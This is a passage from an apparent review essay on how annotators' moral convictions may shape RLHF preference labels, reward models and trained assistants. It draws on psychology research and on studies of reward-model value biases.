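People with strong moral convictions are also less likely to conform to a majority, even when they have to disagree in public. They keep their distance from people who disagree with them. In two studies, participants sat farther away from someone they believed disagreed with them on an issue they moralized. Other research found that this intolerance was stronger when people were doing a demanding mental task at the same time, which suggests that it is fairly automatic.

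Compromise is also harder once a judgment is moral. Delton and colleagues (2020) adapted economic bargaining games to represent political compromises. Participants who held their position as a moral conviction bargained more aggressively and compromised less with someone they thought disagreed with them.

Moral convictions can still change. Evidence on persuasion is mixed, but Skitka and colleagues conclude that people with moral convictions tend to resist practical arguments and respond more to moral ones. They also mention hints that convictions weaken when they conflict with a person's financial interests.

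Moral attitudes seem to last when no one tries to change them. *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* (Luttrell and Togans, 2021) reports five longitudinal studies of attitudes toward 19 topics. The more people saw an attitude as moral, the more consistently they reported it over time, even after controlling for how certain they were.

### Conviction, importance and certainty

Seeing an issue as moral is different from being certain about it or finding it important, even if people hold on to strong opinions of every kind. Someone can be certain that a sentence contains a grammatical error without thinking the error wicked. A mortgage's interest rate can matter enormously to a household that sees nothing moral in it. A person may also feel that eating meat is a moral issue and remain unsure what the right answer is.

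Researchers therefore measure moral conviction separately from how much people care about an issue and how sure they are of being correct. In *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, for example, participants rated all three. In the research on objectivity, conformity and stability, moral conviction still had predictive power when researchers held such ratings constant, which it would not have if it were only importance or certainty. Skitka and colleagues add that measures of attitude strength and moral conviction sometimes predict an outcome in opposite directions.

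A "strongly prefer" rating or a high confidence rating is therefore a poor measure of moral conviction, because an annotator who spots a plain arithmetic mistake would give both.

A questionnaire about general values is no substitute either. *Values in Context* (Teas, Hanson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 3,327 participants on how moral conviction relates to the values of harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Political differences in these relationships varied by issue. Together with earlier research, the results suggest that such values are better at predicting which side people take than whether they consider their position a moral one. An annotator who cares a lot about fairness might therefore still see a prompt about taxes as a technical question.

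### Predictions about annotators

None of these studies involved annotators, so the predictions below are inferences from them. Each prediction compares annotators who have a strong moral conviction about something in a response with annotators who judge the same pair without such a conviction.

| Finding in psychology | Prediction for annotators with a strong conviction | What would count against it |
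|---|---|---|
| Perceived objectivity | They more often say that people who chose the other response are mistaken, not just different in taste | They put disagreement down to taste as often as others do |
| Perceived universality | They apply the same standard to users from countries with different customs | They adjust to the user's country as much as others do |
| Independence from authority | They more often set aside guidelines they think wrong | Reversing a guideline changes their labels as much as it changes other people's |
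| Independence from peers | They change fewer labels after seeing the majority's choice | They change as many labels as others do |
| Resistance to compromise | They choose fewer ties and more extreme ratings | They choose ties and extreme ratings as often as others do |
| Intolerance and disgust | They mark down unrelated qualities of an offending response | Their ratings of those qualities stay the same when researchers remove the offending sentence |
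| More reasons for avoiding meat | They give more reasons for a choice | They give no more reasons than they do on neutral pairs |
| Stability over time | They more often repeat a choice weeks later | They repeat it no more often than others do |

A fair test would also have to measure importance and certainty, since a strong nonmoral preference could produce several of the same results. The effects may well be smaller than in the original studies, because few pairs of responses provoke feelings as strong as abortion does. Skitka and colleagues also list as an open question whether moral convictions outside politics look the same.

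The prediction about guidelines is one of the better supported, but annotators differ from citizens reacting to a court. They are paid and may lose the work if they ignore instructions, so some will probably follow a guideline they consider wrong. The research on persuasion suggests another test, using a guideline that tells annotators to mark down unrequested moral comments. Annotators who consider such comments a duty should comply more often if told that lecturing people is disrespectful than if told only that users find it annoying. If both explanations worked equally well, that would be evidence against applying the persuasion findings to annotation.

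The prediction of fewer ties is less certain, because an annotator can have two conflicting convictions. In the steak example, someone who thinks eating meat and lecturing people are both wrong has a moral reason to choose each response. They might declare a tie more often than someone who cares about neither issue. A test would therefore need to separate response pairs that involve one conviction from pairs that involve two.

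The weakest of these predictions is probably that annotators mark down qualities unrelated to their moral objection. The soup and the stolen pen suggest that a moral objection can affect judgments of other things, but moral vegetarians, contrary to prediction, did not clearly like the flavour of meat less, which suggests the opposite. The research on intolerance concerns people who disagree with the participant, and annotators may not react to a paragraph of text as they would to a person. Researchers could test the prediction directly by giving two groups of annotators the same recipe, adding a sentence that many of them find offensive to one group's copy, and asking both groups to rate the clarity of the cooking instructions. If the ratings differed, the sentence must have caused the difference. Because intolerance was stronger under mental load, the difference should grow when annotators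 have to work quickly.

Extra reasons for a choice would be easy to count in written explanations. Some annotators write more than others, so the comparison should be between each annotator's own explanations on moral and neutral pairs. Recording what the extra reasons are about would also help. Judging by the vegetarians, many will be variations on the moral objection, such as calling a response harmful, irresponsible and a bad influence, rather than separate complaints about its length or layout.

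If the prediction about stability is right, a company that shows annotators some pairs twice and treats consistent answers as a sign of careful work would tend to rate morally driven labels as especially reliable. But an annotator can make the same choice both times without judging what the task asked about.

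## Deciding when a moral reaction contaminates a label

Moral contamination is the part of a label that comes from a moral reaction the annotator was not asked for, so it depends on the task as well as the annotator's reasons. An annotator comparing the two steak recipes might pick B because they think eating meat is wrong. That reason contaminates the label if the company asked which recipe is better written, but not if it asked which response an assistant ought to give.

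The question companies ask annotators is often vague. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers work hard on combining annotators' answers but seldom check what those answers measure. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. An annotator who believes that a good helper speaks up about cruelty could sincerely report that B was more helpful.

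### Three roles for an annotator

Whether a moral reaction belongs in a label depends on why the developer should care what annotators think. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge, supply evidence about some fact, or have their own authority to decide how the system should behave.

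Coyne uses InstructGPT as an example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly by how often those annotators agreed with them. An annotator in this role should imitate the designers, so the developer never wants the annotator's personal moral reaction. Suppose the designers don't want unrequested moral comment in recipes. The annotator who picks B out of concern for animals has made an error, and the designers have no reason to keep that label. The annotator who picks A because lecturing is disrespectful has given the right label by luck. The same conviction could produce a wrong label when the designers do want a warning, for example when a pregnant user asks for a rare steak recipe.

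If annotators supply evidence, whether a moral reaction contaminates a label depends on what the evidence is about. An annotator's view about animals has no bearing on whether the recipe's cooking time is safe, but it may have some bearing on whether users would find B's remark offensive. For questions like the second, Coyne distinguishes annotators who are good at detecting what the community thinks from those who simply belong to a representative sample of it. The developer wants to record the indignation of annotators in a sample, but indignation can mislead annotators who are estimating other people's opinions, since people tend to see their moral convictions as universal and may overestimate how many users share them.

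Coyne also allows for evidence about moral facts. If the question is whether eating meat is wrong, a considered conviction is some evidence. A developer who wanted that kind of evidence would have to say what makes someone a good judge of moral questions, which is much harder than finding someone who knows about cooking times.

Under the authority model, a moral reaction is a legitimate vote, so the developer can't dismiss an annotator's objection to meat or to lecturing as a mistake. But a single annotator has no authority. Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to give them that power. Four people hired through a crowdwork site would not qualify, even if their convictions were sincere.

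A developer can't combine extension with authority, because choosing annotators who agree with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. But annotators may still need different roles for different aspects of one response. Coyne recommends mainly extension for tone, evidence about community standards for offensiveness, and authority for political controversy. The two added sentences in B arguably raise all three issues, which is a reason to ask about each issue separately.

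### What four common requests call for

The table below applies this reasoning to four things developers often ask annotators to judge. It is a proposal, and a developer with different purposes could reasonably fill it in differently.

| Request | Moral reactions that belong in the label | Moral reactions that don't | The steak dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Judgments on moral questions the user raised, or on how the response treats this user | The annotator's own view of the user's aims | The user asked only for a recipe, so a view about meat shouldn't count. The remark counts against B if it would get in this user's way |
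| Harmfulness | Judgments that a response could hurt someone the guidelines cover | Disapproval of a topic or a user when no such harm follows | Concern for animals counts only if the guidelines cover animals |
| Writing quality | None about the content | Approval or disapproval of what a response recommends | Only the clarity, flow and economy of the text should count |
| Overall preference | Undecided | Undecided | Either conviction may count, or neither |

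Harmfulness is harder to judge than it looks. Both responses contain the same recipe, so even an annotator who rightly counts harm to animals has no reason to prefer B unless the two extra sentences might change what the user does. An annotator who picks B simply because it expresses the correct view is rewarding a moral stance rather than judging harm.

Asking for "overall preference" doesn't settle whether moral reactions belong in the label, because the phrase fits all three of Coyne's roles. An annotator who reads "Which response do you prefer?" may try to guess what the company would want, may report a taste as one customer among many, or may vote on how assistants should behave. Coyne notes that a bare question about preference can invite annotators to exercise authority rather than provide evidence. Any personal moral reaction is unwanted if annotators are guessing what the company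 would want, but legitimate if they are voting. If annotators choose different readings, the dataset will mix them, and nobody will be able to separate them afterwards from the labels alone. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

Forcing people to choose one response makes this worse. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses to questions about local life. In 70 percent of cases, a participant accepted more than one. If they had been forced to pick only one, a slight moral leaning could have broken the tie as easily as a slight preference for short answers.

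### Politeness as a moral matter

One objection to all this is that style is never morally neutral, and that only some cultures draw a sharp line between bad manners and bad morals. Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, in *Immorality East and West*, gave students a list of 26 acts and asked whether each was immoral, wrong but not immoral, or not wrong at all. In Beijing, 70 percent called spitting in the street immoral, against 11 percent of Canadians and Australians. For killing a person the figures were 42 and 81 percent. (The remaining Beijing students did think killing was wrong. They may have considered it a matter for the law.)

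In another study, Chinese and American participants largely agreed on which acts were harmful. But the share of Chinese participants who called an act immoral correlated much more strongly with how uncivilized they found it (r = .83) than with how harmful they found it (r = .27).

Some of this difference may be due to translation. *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming* reports that American English separates immoral from uncultured behaviour much more sharply than Mandarin does. But translation can't explain the whole difference, because students in Hong Kong also answered in Chinese and their answers fell between those of the other two groups.

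Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*, asked British, Spanish and Chinese participants about people who litter, jump queues or damage street furniture. The three groups found the acts equally uncivil, but Chinese participants judged the offender more immoral (5.96 on a seven-point scale, against 5.56 for British and 5.63 for Spanish participants). The gap is modest, and all three scores are well above the middle of the scale, so moralizing incivility is not unique to China.

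Standards of politeness differ too. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness. For example, when an Iranian taxi driver offers a free ride, the passenger should insist on paying. A general politeness classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's responses as at least somewhat polite, but in situations that called for taarof, only 41.7 percent met Persian expectations. The study measured etiquette, not moral conviction, so it supports the objection only indirectly.

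The objection defeats any scheme that treats tone or directness as inherently nonmoral, but it is weaker against a definition based on what the developer asked for. If a developer wants a tone that suits Iranian users, an Iranian annotator's feeling that accepting the free ride would be shameful is useful information, but it is irrelevant if the developer wants to know whether the directions to the taxi rank are clear.

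Contamination is harder to define for people who consider courtesy part of good character, because they may have no separate, nonmoral standard of good tone. When they are asked to judge tone, it makes little sense to call their labels contaminated.

### Harms the guidelines missed

Moral reactions can also be right. People who write annotation guidelines can't foresee every harm, and an annotator's unease may be the first sign of one they missed.

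The best evidence for this comes from images. For *Just a strange pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues had 637 people rate 1,000 AI-generated pictures, together with their prompts, for bias, violence and sexual content. The annotators left 5,372 optional comments, many of which raised moral or emotional concerns outside those categories. Some worried that a child hanging from a roof might fall. Others found distorted faces disturbing, or invoked purity, a moral concern related to disgust. They mentioned fear more than any other emotion, and often did so even for pictures they had marked as not harmful.

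*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports that automated safety classifiers often missed bias that a demographically diverse group of raters had flagged. It counts these cases as false negatives, which assumes that the diverse raters were right. The comparison also used the higher of each rater's two scores, for harm to themselves and harm to others, which made findings of harm more likely.

Neither study shows that the extra reactions were responses to real dangers. A distorted face may be unpleasant without hurting anyone. But some of the reactions, like the worry about the child, are plainly about harm, and a developer should not ignore them.

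An annotator's moral reaction can be valuable and still not belong in a particular label. Suppose an annotator is asked which of two answers about driving home after two glasses of wine is better written, and picks the clumsier one because the other makes light of the risk. That label trains the reward model on a false judgment about writing, and nobody at the company learns that one of the answers was dangerous. The company can call the label contaminated and still take the annotator's concern seriously, but it needs to collect that concern separately from the choice between A and B, in a place where someone will read it.

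### Discarding unwelcome values

The most political objection is that developers can use "contamination" as a respectable word for opinions they dislike. A company could dismiss concern for animals as contamination while treating its own distaste for lecturing as common sense. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related point about measures of harm. In one study, men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, so choosing a single "correct" label can also mean choosing, without saying so, whose values define harm.

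Developers can also discard real opinions by accident when they filter out spammers, the people who click through a task without doing it. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common ways of detecting spammers and found that they often removed honest annotators who disagreed with the majority. The methods work best on random clicking, but most real spammers gave answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Removing more than about 5 percent of annotators made the average label less accurate.

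Filtering for consistency can have a similar effect. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators who were least consistent on similar prompts, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. The filter therefore pushed the results towards stricter judgments, even though ideology and demographics barely predicted who was inconsistent.

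These findings belong to research that treats disagreement among annotators as information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) describes how researchers first tried to eliminate disagreement, then began using it to improve models. It argues that researchers should now preserve disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it reflects the diversity of human values. It cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which more than 30 percent of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases looked like pure error.

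Chua and colleagues go further and argue that picking a single winner discards valid preferences. In their study, three participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79 percent of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced the same result for about 80 percent of prompts. The participants' written justifications are more persuasive. On a question about solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Keeping only the winner would discard the second answer, although two people had a sensible reason for accepting it.

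Still, not every disagreement is worth keeping in every label. Even Xu and colleagues count a label as an error if the annotator misunderstood the instructions. An annotator who is asked to judge prose but votes on the ethics of meat has given an invalid answer, though their moral view is legitimate.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons labels can differ. Annotators may have misunderstood or misperformed the task, the instructions may have been ambiguous, or annotators may hold different values. Better training may help with misunderstandings and clearer wording with ambiguity, but a difference in values calls for deliberation about whose view should count. They admit that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, since clarifying a word like "harmful" often means choosing between values.

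Separating disagreement from carelessness is possible in principle. *NUTMEG* (2025) is a statistical method that allows different groups to have different correct answers. In simulations, it estimated annotators' competence about equally well for majority and minority groups, but it performed poorly when too few minority annotators had judged an item.

A developer can guard against the abuse by writing down what a label is for before seeing the results, and by treating moral reactions the same way whichever response they favour. If concern for animals shouldn't affect a judgment of writing quality, neither should indignation about lecturing. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the developer still chooses the question, and a company that asks only about writing quality can avoid finding out what annotators think about animals. Coyne would at least want such a company to admit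 that it is following its own judgment. If it advertised its annotators as independent or representative while filtering them for agreement, it would appear to share responsibility for its model while keeping most of the control.

### A working test

These considerations suggest that a label is contaminated if it would change with the annotator's moral view of the content, even though the quality the annotator was asked to judge stayed the same.

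Suppose annotators are asked which of the two responses to the steak dinner request is better written. Those who picked A for its brevity or B for its friendliness would make the same choice after a change of heart about meat. An annotator who picked B because eating meat is wrong might well switch to A, and one who picked A because they objected to lecturing might switch to B. These last two labels both fail the test, although one favors B and the other favors A.

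Now suppose a representative panel has to decide whether assistants should make such remarks at all. The requested quality is then the panel members' moral views. Those views can't change while the requested quality stays fixed, so there is no contamination under the test. For harmfulness, nobody can apply the test until the guidelines specify whose harm counts.

Contamination is often a matter of degree. If a change of moral view would lower an annotator's chance of picking B from 80 percent to 60, the moral reaction contributed to the label but didn't fully determine it. An annotator who dislikes lecturing and also finds A much better written would pick A even without that dislike, so the label isn't contaminated. The same dislike could decide the label when the two responses are closer in quality.

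No one can change an annotator's convictions and rerun the choice, so in practice the test needs a substitute, such as editing the response. Oesterling and colleagues built models of individual annotators from their past labels and checked whether the models could predict how the annotators would respond to edited text. But an edit can easily change too much. Deleting the two sentences from B removes the moral comment but also shortens the recipe, so an annotator who then switched to B might be reacting to either change. A better edit would replace them with two equally long and clear sentences about something morally neutral, such as how to rest the meat. The alternative is to leave the responses alone and compare annotators who hold different moral views but judge the requested quality the same way.

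## Evidence that annotators' moral views reach labels and trained models

An annotator's moral conviction about meat can change an assistant only if it changes some labels, those labels change the reward model, and the reward model changes the assistant. Researchers have studied each step separately, but nobody seems to have traced the effect of a moral conviction through all three.

There is decent evidence that annotators' moral values have a small effect on how they rate harm or offensiveness. There is almost no evidence on whether those values affect choices between two responses. More is known about how labels affect trained models. Labels shape reward models, but so do the language models that developers build reward models from, and an unwelcome moral slant could come from either.

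### Annotators' traits and ratings of harm

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, which produced 15,000 ratings.

To get prompts that people would disagree about, the researchers took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to plainly dangerous. One series begins with a question about the legal steps for buying a gun and ends with a request for a guide to smuggling guns. Other models then tagged every version with the harms it might lead to and the values at stake, such as privacy or animal welfare. A search algorithm chose 150 of the 62,612 versions to cover a wide range of harms and values, aiming to take 64 percent of them from the three middle levels of danger.

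The annotators lived in the United States and were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The researchers took the first 108 people to sign up from a pool that had passed an English test, then dropped eight who failed attention checks. Each person reported demographic traits such as age, education and politics, and completed questionnaires on values, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. They also completed a questionnaire on moral foundations, which a popular theory in psychology describes as the basic concerns behind people's moral judgments. This version measured five: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

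Annotators then rated each prompt from 0 to 100, assuming that an AI assistant would answer it helpfully and accurately. The scale ran from a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 to a question about trafficking children at 100. They were instructed to use their own values and judgment for everything in between.

Many of the 21 psychological measures overlapped, so Li and colleagues condensed them into three factors. The first contrasts authority and power with concern for everyone's welfare. The second combines concern for harm and fairness with empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. The third contrasts tradition and purity with pleasure and novelty. The researchers then used statistical models to predict the ratings from these factors, ten demographic traits and the tags on the prompts.

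| Predictors | Share of variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Annotator traits | 2.3% |
| Annotator traits and their combinations with one another | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt | 27.3% |
| Features of the prompt and annotator traits | 30.7% |

The 2.3 percent figure is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15 between a rating and everything the researchers measured about the annotator. Moral values account for only part of that. The strongest predictors were experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media, both of which were associated with higher ratings. Annotators who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ratings.

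Li and colleagues reply that traits could never have explained much of the variation, because most of it lies between prompts. This is partly right. An annotator's traits stay the same across all 150 prompts, so alone they can only predict whether someone generally rates high or low. Predicting who objects to what requires interaction terms, which let a trait's effect depend on the content of the prompt. The study found 21 significant interactions, but they were tiny. In the largest, annotators who scored one standard deviation higher on the authority factor reacted more strongly to sexual content by 0.036 standard deviations of the ratings, which is less than two points on the 100-point scale.

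Annotators differed in ways that the questionnaires missed. GPT-4.1 predicted 50 of a person's ratings with an average error of about 20 points when given that person's other 100 ratings, compared with about 25 points when given the group's average ratings instead. Some of this improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale rather than what they value. People also don't always rate similar prompts alike, which accounts for some of the remaining error.

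These numbers are hard to apply to preference labels. The prompts were unusually divisive, which probably made annotators' traits matter more than they would on everyday requests. But two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the large effect of subject matter drops out and a slight moral leaning can have relatively more influence. The annotators also rated prompts rather than responses. The instructions invited them to use their own values, so a moral reaction that raised someone's harm rating mostly wouldn't count as contamination under the working test.

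### Moral foundations and offensive language

PluriHarms can't isolate the effect of moral foundations because it blends them with other traits, but an earlier study of offensive language can. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries. Each person rated about 40 social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", then filled in a newer moral foundations questionnaire with six scales.

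Two of the six, Care and Purity, helped explain why regions rated the comments differently. Care is concern about hurting people physically or emotionally, and Purity is concern about contamination of body or spirit. A person who scored one point above their country's average on Care (on a scale from 1 to 5) rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the difference was 0.05 points.

Both effects are statistically solid because the sample is large, but they are small. Within each region the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points, and a one-point difference in Care corresponded to about a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings. Most people score high on Care, so few annotators are several points apart. If the standard deviation of Care scores was about 0.7 points, which is plausible, Care would explain roughly half a percent of the variation in ratings. Stable differences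 between individuals explained 39.5 percent. Some people call far more things offensive than others do, but moral foundations do little to predict which people those are.

Annotators who pick high numbers on every questionnaire could produce a similar pattern. *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues' 2024 paper on the dataset, describes a cluster of annotators who agreed more than anyone else with all six sets of moral statements, and the same habit might lead them to call more comments offensive. But if that habit were the whole explanation, all six foundations should have been related to the offensiveness labels, and some were not.

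As in PluriHarms, the researchers asked for something close to a moral judgment. They describe offensiveness as a matter of right and wrong language, and half of the annotators had to decide for themselves what it meant. The other half read a definition of extreme offensiveness that mentioned profanity, rudeness and intent to insult. Regional differences were somewhat smaller in that half but remained. Comparing the effect of Care in the two halves would come closer to measuring contamination, because annotators who read the definition knew what to look for.

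In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) asked 57 students, activists and researchers to judge YouTube comments about scandals and controversies involving six celebrities, such as J.K. Rowling and Andrew Tate. They used a moral foundations questionnaire to divide the annotators into groups of 41 and 16. The smaller group cared more about loyalty, authority and purity.

Annotators rated how unacceptable each comment was from 1 to 4, and both groups averaged 2.03. The groups' ratings differed significantly for four of the six celebrities, but not all in the same direction, so the differences cancelled out overall. The largest gap between the groups' averages was 0.22 points, for comments about Ellen DeGeneres.

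Annotators also had to say whether each comment attacked the celebrity, defended them or did neither. The two groups answered differently, although the question was about what the writer meant and the annotator's own morals shouldn't affect the answer. The smaller group classed 21 percent of comments about Rowling as attacks on her, compared with 13 percent for the larger group, and 61 percent of comments about Tate as defending him, compared with 71 percent.

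If those gaps are real, moral outlook affected a judgment that wasn't supposed to be moral. But each annotator read only 35 comments per celebrity, so the two groups read partly different comments. The significance test also treats every label as independent, although the smaller group's labels came from only 16 people. A better analysis would compare the groups on the same comments.

Two other projects offer limited evidence. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that modelling annotators individually improves a classifier of moral language most for authority and purity, the foundations on which annotators also agree least. This is consistent with annotators bringing their own moral views to the labels, but the comparison distinguishes them only by how they label. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset of hate speech, records annotators' moral foundations scores but leaves their influence on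 the labels to future work.

### Choices between responses

No published study appears to have measured annotators' moral conviction about individual comparisons between model responses. Without one, nobody can say whether moralized judgments make up closer to 1 percent or 20 percent of preference labels.

The studies of harm and offensiveness can't fill this gap, because a person's general moral concerns poorly predict their moral conviction about a particular issue. An annotator with an average Care score may still be appalled by one response about veal, and averaging over thousands of comments would hide that reaction. The small effects reported so far could therefore mean either that moral reactions are rare but strong or that they hardly matter.

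### Whose opinions reward models match

If moral reactions affect some labels, a reward model trained on those labels might agree with some people's opinions more than with others'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven publicly available reward models for this, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys.

Elle gave the reward model each question as a prompt and each possible answer as a response, then converted the scores into percentages with a formula that extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. If the reward model scored "yes" much higher than "no", for instance, Elle treated it as mostly answering yes. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

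How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, with respondents from many countries, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of American groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, and were further from people with extreme political views. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a group barely brought it closer to that group.

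The similar rankings suggest a shared cause, which could be the method itself. Suppose a reward model scores "yes" just 0.1 points above "no", which converts to 52 percent yes. A group that splits evenly then matches the model almost perfectly, at about 0.98, while a group in which 90 percent say yes gets only about 0.62, even though the model also favors "yes". If reward models tend to give similar scores to the different answers to a survey question, evenly divided groups will rank high on all of them and groups with strong shared opinions will rank low. That might be why people with extreme views ranked so low.

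Even if the rankings reflect real opinions, the study doesn't show where the reward models got them. Elle compared the models with survey respondents rather than with the annotators who supplied the training labels. Most of the data also date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may give different results.

### Values inherited from pretraining

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on large amounts of text, called the base model, and training it further on preference labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked to what extent the base model's value biases remain after this further training.

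Researchers compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama, Meta's family of models, or Gemma, Google's. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word) as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This covered every possible one-token answer, so the researchers didn't have to choose which ones to test.

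Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", relatively high, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or about 0.4 standard deviations between the averages), and it reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. On questions about something good, Llama-based models also ranked moral words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked those about care, loyalty and purity higher. On negative questions, only the result for care clearly reversed as expected.

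The base models differed in the same way before anyone had trained them on preferences. Christian and colleagues showed this partly with a measure derived from the mathematics of training on feedback. Let p be the probability that Gemma answers with a given word and q the probability that Llama does. Apart from a constant and a choice of scale, log q − log p is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama if a developer trained Gemma on it. Words that neither model would ever say can produce huge values, so the researchers weighted the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

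score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score for the greatest-thing question and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models the researchers tried, and the gap generally grew with model size.

These results don't show whether preference labels would remove the difference. To find out, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same settings and data for both. They varied the source and number of labels between runs, using about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset and sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback.

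On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training. The number of labels affected the gap more than their source did. With roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, the gap between Llama and Gemma largely closed. It did not close for reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, even after 100,000. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

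These experiments are good evidence that labels change a reward model's values. During training, the Gemma version raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama version raised its scores for words like "families", so the two moved towards each other. The experiments are also good evidence that two reward models can learn from the same labels and still end up with different values, a difference the annotators can't have caused.

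Suppose an auditor finds that a reward model scores the steak recipe with the remark about animals above the plain one. Annotators may have preferred such remarks, or the base model may already have associated talk of care with good answers and the labels may have contained too few recipes to change that. The auditor could train reward models from two different base models on the same labels. If the slant changes, it comes at least partly from pretraining. The auditor could then train reward models from one base model on labels from different annotators, where a change would mean that the slant comes at least partly from the labels.

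This evidence is limited because the experiments used one-word answers and small models. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer answers gave similar results, but a preference for the word "love" still differs from a preference for a paragraph of moral advice.

### Tests of bias, safety and morality

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested longer texts in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*. They turned existing tests of safety, morality and stereotyping into pairs of responses, ran 27 models on them, and examined five leading reward models closely.

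Each item in one test describes a situation and two possible actions, one of which breaks a social norm. Without being given the norm, the five reward models scored the acceptable action higher in 88 to 95 percent of pairs. On a test of safe and unsafe answers, they scored the safe answer higher in 84 to 92 percent of pairs. The reward models clearly distinguish conventional right from wrong, but these tests don't show whether they learned to do so from annotators or from pretraining.

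Some of the models' apparent moral failings came from the wording of the test. The largest of the five models picked the acceptable action in only 39 percent of matched pairs from a test of everyday ethics. When the prompt specified what to look for, it got 99.6 percent right. Someone who had seen only the first result might have concluded that the model's annotators had unusual moral views.

The stereotype tests are more useful for tracing causes. All five reward models leaned towards stereotyped sentences about gender, and four leaned towards stereotyped sentences about occupations, but all five leaned away from stereotyped sentences about religion. In some models these tendencies nearly cancelled out when averaged, so a single bias score would have hidden them. Across the wider set of models, the base-model family predicted avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes better than rank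 on a standard benchmark did, which agrees with the work on Llama and Gemma.

Base models and labels don't fully explain a reward model's slant either. Another test presents the same sentence with male and female pronouns. The reward model Skywork-8B gave the male version the higher score in about 73 percent of pairs. INF-ORM-70B, which also builds on Llama and learned from data derived from Skywork's preference data, did so in about 53 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no preference. The two models differ in size and training method, so some of the slant may come from choices unrelated to anyone's values. Wording also mattered here, as an explicit instruction to complete the sentence reduced Skywork-8B's figure to about 61 percent.

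### From the reward model to the assistant

The last step has the least direct evidence, because neither Christian and colleagues nor Ghazaryan and Dönmez used their reward models to train an assistant. Two other studies examined how preference training affects the finished model, but their results differ.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values of Llama and Qwen models during training. The models mostly acquired their values while learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training. Preference training on popular datasets rarely changed those values much, possibly because the two responses in a typical pair express similar values, so choosing between them teaches the model little about values. When the researchers used artificial data with controlled values, the effect on the models' values also depended on the training algorithm, even when the preferences were the same.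 If the result for popular datasets holds generally, a modest amount of moral contamination in ordinary preference data may have little effect on an assistant's values.

The other study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), found that models trained on the preferences of different social groups behaved differently. Its 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, rated model responses for qualities such as toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness. Conservatives rated the responses 27.9 percent higher on emotional awareness than liberals did.

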